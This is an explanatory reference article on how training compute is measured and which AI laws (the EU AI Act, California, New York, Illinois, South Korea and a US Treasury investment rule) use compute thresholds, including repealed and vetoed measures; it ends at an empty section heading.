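# Compute thresholds in AI law: which jurisdictions have them, which do not, and how training compute is counted

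## Training compute and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most AI laws have no compute threshold, but since 2023 several governments have set one, usually at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If training a model takes more operations than the threshold, its developer must notify a regulator, publish safety documents or test the model. These duties apply before anyone has established whether that particular model is dangerous.

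### Operations, and the speed of chips

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training sets. In each round of training, the model makes a prediction from data, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. Each round takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Most of these involve numbers with a fractional part, which computers store in a format called floating point, so training compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some statutes also count integer (whole-number) operations.

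FLOP measures an amount of computing work, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip does that work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. The two measures are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed.

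*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the conversion for one chip. An Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work, has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so at full speed the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed. A threshold in FLOP applies to the total, however long the run takes. Older papers, such as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), give totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, although the name sounds like a speed.

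### The 6ND approximation

Nobody has to watch the chips to arrive at a figure. For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two quantities that it chooses in advance:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training.

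The 6 comes from a count by Kaplan and colleagues. For each token, the model first runs forwards, from input to prediction, and uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4 per parameter, because at every layer the computer has to calculate one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the values the layer received from the previous layer. The total is therefore 6 operations per parameter per token, multiplied by N parameters and D tokens.

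Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient worked example because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's figure in the same paper is also 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a bit more than a third of 10^26, the threshold other jurisdictions use. By the formula, the model passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of this size. A small model can be trained on a great deal of data and stay below both thresholds. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters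 and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The approximation leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the step in which a transformer relates each token to others in the text. The computation for that part grows with the context length, which is how much text the model handles at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, omitted this part because attention typically took less than 10% of the total. The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues imply that the ratio of omitted to counted work is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a model 10,000 wide, that is about 7% at 8,000 tokens, the context length of Llama's main pre-training stage. At 128,000 tokens, the length Meta moved to afterwards, the omitted work would slightly exceed the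 counted work. The approximation is therefore reliable for most of a typical run but poor for long-context training.

N also needs a definition. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 2020 study left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted them. This hardly matters for a very large model. The treatment of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, matters a great deal. *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters, which is the right choice for measuring computation because idle parameters do no arithmetic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters gives 1.2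 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the highest threshold now in law.

These figures are for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Laws differ on whether later stages also count.

### Compute as a first filter

Legislators want laws to cover the models that could cause large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that potential directly. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that training compute is the best available proxy for the limited purpose of identifying models that deserve a closer look.

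Supporters of compute thresholds rely on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute have lower loss, meaning less error in their predictions, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage because people can misuse them in more ways and more people come to depend on them. The link between compute and loss is the best established. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer chooses model size and data well, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute, such as from 10^25 to 10^26, would cut loss by about 11%. This figure is an extrapolation, since they fitted their curves to models far smaller than any that a threshold now covers.

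Training compute also has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it from the planned number of parameters and tokens, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, before training starts. Capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until there is a model. Compute is hard to game. A developer might easily tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Cloud providers can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

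A compute threshold also exempts universities and most start-ups, which do not spend enough on one model to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. This exemption will cover fewer developers as computing gets cheaper. By the same paper's figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles in a little over two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

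Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between training compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to base a law on. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Models also perform better when they use more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Some harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorised data, already occur in models far below 10^25 FLOP. Hooker adds that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

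Her model comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they are based on parameters alone, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. Training Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 176 billion parameters would reach that amount in under 700 billion tokens. Some of the apparent efficiency of smaller models is therefore compute used on more data instead of more parameters. Her wider point still holds, though. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 6 × 10^24 in three years, which is also below the EU's threshold.

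Heim and Koessler concede much of this, calling compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They reply to Hooker that the threshold should decide which models get a closer examination, and that the results of that examination should decide most of the safeguards the developer must adopt. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold this way. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that number. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost only the cost of some tests and paperwork.

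That answer works well for harmless models above the threshold but much less well for dangerous models below it, because nobody is prompted to examine them. Recent evidence makes this the more serious problem. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes training after the pre-training stage. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be over the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most". Even so, the statement covers some models that had advanced the frontier of capability.

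Kaplan's figures also suggest a looser link between pre-training loss and capability. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, had almost the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. IT之家 reports that Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. This stage can raise capability a great deal without changing pre-training loss. If these figures, which come from the companies themselves, are right, they weaken the case for measuring pre-training compute alone, which Heim and Koessler recommended because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1%. They also mean that a 10^26 threshold applied to each model in isolation would miss some of the most capable models of 2026.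 That is at least as much a reason to question the level of the threshold as to question counting operations at all.

### Three kinds of rule

A law can put training compute to different uses, and the burden on developers varies a good deal with the use.

Some rules require the developer to report the compute figure itself. Under such a rule, Meta would send a regulator the number 3.8 × 10^25, perhaps with the method used to calculate it.

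Other rules use the compute figure only to determine which developers have certain other duties. Under California's law, a developer has to work out whether its model passes 10^26 operations, and if it does, the developer must do things such as publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, and disclosing the compute total is not among them. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, a developer that meets only the compute threshold publishes a high-level transparency report, while one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. Similarly, once a general-purpose model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk,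 and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A third kind of rule requires every developer within the law's scope to record how much compute it used, whether 10^22 FLOP or 10^26, and to keep the record for a regulator. This rule needs no threshold, so a law that imposes only this duty is not a compute-threshold law, even though it mentions compute.

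One statute may mix these rules, so the term "compute reporting" is unclear unless the reader knows which of them it refers to. If a statute has only a trigger, the public may never learn how much compute was used to train a model. California's law had been in force for eleven months when Anthropic's rough statement about its own models made news.

As of December 2026, few jurisdictions have a compute threshold. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Illinois also uses 10^26. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a system must also meet further criteria before the safety duties apply.

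## The laws and rules that set a compute threshold today

By December 2026 six legal instruments with a compute threshold were in force or awaiting their start date. Five of them, the laws of the EU, South Korea and three American states, regulate companies that develop or supply AI. The sixth, which comparisons often leave out, is a United States Treasury rule that regulates investors in Chinese technology. The thresholds range from 10^23 to 10^26 operations. A developer above the EU threshold can still argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties, but the three American states do not allow that argument.

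### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tools can show that a model has such capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model is also presumed to have them if the cumulative computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This summary follows the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the provision that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

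A provider can contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's published answers on general-purpose models, a provider must notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, and may argue in the same notice that the model is not among the most advanced or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, including the time the provider spent waiting for the decision.

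The argument becomes easier to make as the most advanced models improve, because the comparison is with them. Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, was close to the frontier in July 2024. A company that used the same compute today to build a model of the same ability would still have to notify the Commission, but it would have a good case that the model was well behind the frontier.

The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which include training compute, the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Article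 51 sets no minimum amount of compute for a designation, so the Commission can designate an unusually capable model that took little compute to train, but only if someone notices the model and the Commission decides to act.

The 10^23 FLOP figure often mentioned in accounts of EU law comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, not from the Act. The guidelines help companies decide whether they have a general-purpose AI model, since the duties in this part of the Act apply only to those models. The Commission's criterion covers a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large data set. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size reaches it after about 17 trillion tokens. Llama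 3 8B, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would count as general-purpose under the guidelines, but it is far below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act would presume systemic risk.

The 10^23 criterion is only indicative. A model above it may fall outside the category if it lacks significant generality, and a model below it may still qualify if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from the criterion will probably have to defend its reasoning.

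The duties fall on the "provider", the entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This includes companies established outside the EU. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), or inside another product. Internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

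The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission offered to work with providers for the first year of those duties, and its enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 some older models above 10^25 FLOP are still in their transition period.

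The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but left the compute threshold unchanged. The regulation's recitals deal with matters such as staff training in AI, the definition of a safety component, and a new ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and Article 51 has no such label. The 10^25 presumption and the power to designate smaller models therefore remain as adopted in 2024. The 10^23 criterion is in separate guidelines, which the Commission can revise without amending the Act.

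### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the definition in section 22757.11(i) of the state's Business and Professions Code. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) puts it in section 1420(9) of the General Business Law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has it in section 5.

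A model counts as a foundation model only if it is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This excludes specialised systems, however much compute their training takes. A model trained only on protein sequences to predict protein shapes would fall outside all three laws even if its training took 10^27 operations.

Under California's definition, unlike the EU presumption, a developer cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless or out of date, and officials cannot extend coverage to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

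The laws impose duties on the developer of such a model. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the definition. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, months before the count passes 10^26. The Illinois definition covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model but doesn't mention intention. It probably has the same effect, because "initiates the training of" would otherwise mean very little, but the argument for early coverage is a bit weaker.

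New York's law does not cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, because they are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same should hold in California and Illinois, because their definitions also depend on who trained the model.

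All three laws reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, and affiliates include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A small frontier developer owned by a large retailer would count as large, but an independent start-up with hardly any sales would not, even if it had spent a billion dollars on training. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2026 enters the category on 1 January 2027.

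Smaller frontier developers still have some duties, but the main civil-penalty provisions in California and New York apply only to large ones. Passing 10^26 operations therefore has much milder consequences in those states for a company below the revenue threshold.

California's law is the only one of the three already in force. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025. The bill set no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule for new statutes. The law has no clause on territorial scope, and its duties apply to developers that train a frontier model or make one available to others, wherever that happens. This hardly matters for most of the leading American developers, which have their headquarters in California. A developer with no presence in the state could dispute whether the law binds it, but would have to rely on general limits to a state's power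 over conduct outside its borders. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, initially combined the 10^26 figure with a cost threshold. A model counted as a frontier model only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and its compute cost was above $100 million. Developers had to calculate that cost by pricing the final training run at the average published rates for cloud computing in the United States when training began. The main duties applied to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

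The original act also covered smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, even if it used fewer than 10^26 operations. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so New York's threshold for distilled models would have been lower than the EU's.

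Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature replaced its text before the duties began. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracking page *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new version drops both cost tests and the rule on distilled models, and adopts California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. It moves the start date from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

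The amendment frees some developers from additional obligations but can impose them on others. Morrison Foerster describes it as narrowing the group, which is right for a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. The original act would have treated that laboratory as a large developer once it had spent enough on training. But an established company that trained a single model just above 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the original act if the model cost less than $100 million, and at Heim and Koessler's price it would have cost about $70 million. Under the amendment, the same company is a large frontier developer if its revenue is high enough. This example depends on the price, and the published cloud rates that New York used could have pushed the cost above $100 million.

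The loss of the distillation rule is the bigger change to the threshold's reach. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one because the result is cheaper to run and keeps much of the ability. Such a model could be a frontier model in its own right under the original act, but under the amended act it is one only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations. Few distilled models are likely to come near that. If Anthropic's disclosure about the compute behind its 2026 models is accurate, very capable models can now stay below this figure, and the deleted rule would have covered distilled ones that the threshold misses.

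New York's act defines its territorial reach in section 1425, which limits it to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That wording covers a model trained elsewhere if its developer makes it available in New York. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The original exemption was not limited to institutions in the state. The amended act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a publicly supported research computing project. The New York and Illinois definitions of a "person" cover only individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a government agency that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer in either state.

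Illinois was the third state to legislate. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act follows the same core template as California and New York, with added duties for developers such as a mandatory independent audit. The compute figure and revenue test are unchanged from that template.

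The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its two most demanding duties start a year later. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. Annual audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Transparency reports and incident reports have no separate start date, so they begin in January 2027. During 2027, a large frontier developer's transparency report must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. Companies that already publish one under California's law will be able to use that.

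Section 18 is the clearest Illinois provision on where the law applies. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, in whole or in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. New York has a similar filing rule. From 1 January 2027, a large developer that offers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations across the United States will have to follow three state laws.

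### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties where the cumulative compute used to train an AI system is at or above a threshold set by presidential decree. That decree, the Enforcement Decree, took effect with the Act and sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The American state laws require more than 10^26, but nobody can estimate training compute closely enough for this difference to matter.

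The decree also requires that the system use state-of-the-art AI technology and pose a level of risk that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. A system must meet all of the criteria, so it is exempt if it is below 10^26 FLOP, if its technology is no longer among the most advanced, or if its potential effects are limited.

This makes South Korea's rule the narrowest of those based on 10^26. It is also narrower than the EU's. In the EU, passing 10^25 triggers the extra duties unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. In South Korea, a system that passes 10^26 must also meet the two added criteria, and no provision extends these duties to smaller systems. The added criteria have no numbers attached, so a company near the threshold can't tell from its compute total alone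 whether it is covered. Coverage will depend largely on how the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, interprets "state-of-the-art" as the technology changes.

Systems that meet all the criteria are usually called "high-performance AI" in English. The Act also has a "high-impact AI" category, which has no compute threshold and depends on use in sensitive fields such as health care, energy and hiring. This category is unrelated to the "high-impact capabilities" in the EU Act.

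The Act applies to AI business operators, which include companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services based on it. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in South Korea, so it can apply to a foreign developer with no office there. AI used solely for national defence or security is exempt. The ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, so the safety duties are in force but have had little enforcement in 2026.

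### The US outbound investment rule

Part 850 of Title 31 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets the lowest binding threshold of the six instruments. The Treasury Department issued the rule in October 2024 under an August 2023 executive order, and the rule has applied since 2 January 2025. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. An investor must find out how much compute the Chinese company has used to train its systems, because that amount can determine whether the investment is allowed.

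The rule requires an investor to notify the Treasury of a transaction if the Chinese company develops an AI system trained using more than 10^23 computational operations (section 850.217). It prohibits the transaction if the system was trained using more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences (section 850.224). The threshold for biological data is lower because of a concern about weapons, and biological models generally use much less compute than language models.

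An American venture fund could buy shares in a private Chinese start-up whose largest model took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as much as Qwen3-8B, but it would have to notify the Treasury. The investment would be illegal if the start-up had used that much compute to train a model on protein sequences, or if it had trained a language model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Compute is one of several alternative tests in the Treasury rule, so an investment can fall within the rule at any level of compute. South Korea, by contrast, requires a system to meet every criterion. The Treasury rule prohibits investment in developing AI systems exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, and requires notification for some other purposes, such as cybersecurity applications and the control of robots. It applies to any AI system, general-purpose or not, so it can cover specialised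 biological models.

The duties fall on "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company also has obligations for the foreign companies it controls. The target must have a specified connection to China, which here includes Hong Kong and Macau. Some investments are exempt, such as publicly traded shares that give the investor no more than standard minority rights. The rule applies only if the investor knows, or has reason to know after a reasonable inquiry, the facts that bring the transaction within it.

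Comparisons of AI laws may omit the rule because a developer that exceeds one of its compute thresholds does not have to file anything or run tests. It still meets this reference's definition of a regime because it is a legal instrument that attaches a consequence to a compute threshold. For a Chinese developer seeking American investment, that consequence may be more serious than having to publish a transparency report.

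Congress has since given the programme a basis in statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025. The statute extends the restrictions to more countries and technologies and gives the Treasury 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to issue new regulations. It did not amend Part 850, so the thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 apply until new regulations replace them.

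### The six instruments side by side

| Instrument | Figure and provision | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Territorial reach | Conditions besides compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, Article 51(2). Non-binding guidelines use 10^23 to identify general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based | None for the presumption, which the provider can contest. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 |
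| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, Business and Professions Code section 22757.11(i) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | No territorial clause | Must be a foundation model. Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations, General Business Law section 1420(9) | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers; academic research in the state is exempt | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
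| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations, section 5 | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers | Filing duty covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois | Same as California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, set by the Enforcement Decree under Article 32 | In force since 22 January 2026; fines on hold for at least a year | AI business operators | Includes conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users | Must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk |
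| US outbound investment rule | Notification above 10^23 operations, 31 CFR 850.217. Prohibition above 10^25, or 10^24 for biological sequence data, 31 CFR 850.224 | In force since 2 January 2025; new regulations due by March 2027 | US investors and the foreign companies they control | US persons anywhere who invest in companies linked to China, Hong Kong or Macau | Must be a covered transaction, and the investor must know the relevant facts. Certain end uses trigger the rule at any level of compute |

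## Thresholds that were repealed, never adopted or only proposed

Comparisons of AI laws often list thresholds that, as of December 2026, have no legal force. Three come from American measures of 2023 to 2025: an executive order that President Donald Trump revoked, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and an export rule that the Commerce Department abandoned before companies had to comply. Others are in bills that Congress has not passed. Most of these thresholds use the same number, 10^26 operations, which is now in four of the six regimes.

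### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed reporting rule

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. The companies had to report their training plans, protections against theft, who held the model's weights (the parameter values that training produces), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

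Commerce was supposed to define which models the duty covered, and the order set interim thresholds until it did. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached in October 2023. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, which some models exceeded. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP by the company's own count.

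Under a separate hardware threshold, anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power if the machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. This last figure measures speed rather than total computation. A cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips, at their rated speed, to qualify. Running at full speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The reporting duty therefore showed the government where a very large training run could take place, even if none had started. Senate bill S. 5616, introduced in the previous U.S. Congress and never enacted, used the same 10^20 figure to define a "covered data center".

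By January 2024, Commerce had begun requiring reports under the order, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, "covered U.S. persons" would have sent the Bureau a report every quarter and answered its follow-up questions.

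The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also covered activities companies planned for the next six months, so a company could have had to report a model before training began. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* interprets the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation of AI. The Bureau had not issued a final rule by then, so its proposal was not binding. The revocation removed the instruction on which the proposal mainly rested but did not affect its other legal basis, the Defense Production Act. A later administration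 could try again as long as Congress keeps that Act in force. For now, American developers have no federal duty to report a training run because of its size.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

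The cost condition would have raised the effective threshold above 10^26 operations. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would reach $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26. If that price halved, a model would need about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to qualify. As prices fall, more developers can reach a fixed compute threshold, but a cost condition exempts those whose spending stays below it. New York's original RAISE Act combined the same two conditions.

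SB 1047 would have required more of developers than California's current law does. They would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, follow a written safety protocol, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill defined those clusters using the executive order's figure of 10^20 operations per second.

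Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting to the compute threshold itself. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and no cost condition. His objection applies equally to SB 53, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem. The bills differ more in the duties they impose, since SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure.

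### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it limited exports of advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also controlled exports of AI model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies.

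The control covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. An export licence serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights. Llama 3.1 405B was outside the rule both because Meta had published its weights and because its training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was well below the threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement staff not to apply it, and said a formal notice would follow. The 10^26 control on weights therefore never restricted an export in practice. Any comparison that lists it as current law is probably based on the January publication and does not reflect the May announcement.

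Export policy has since focused on access to hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

### The 2026 executive order

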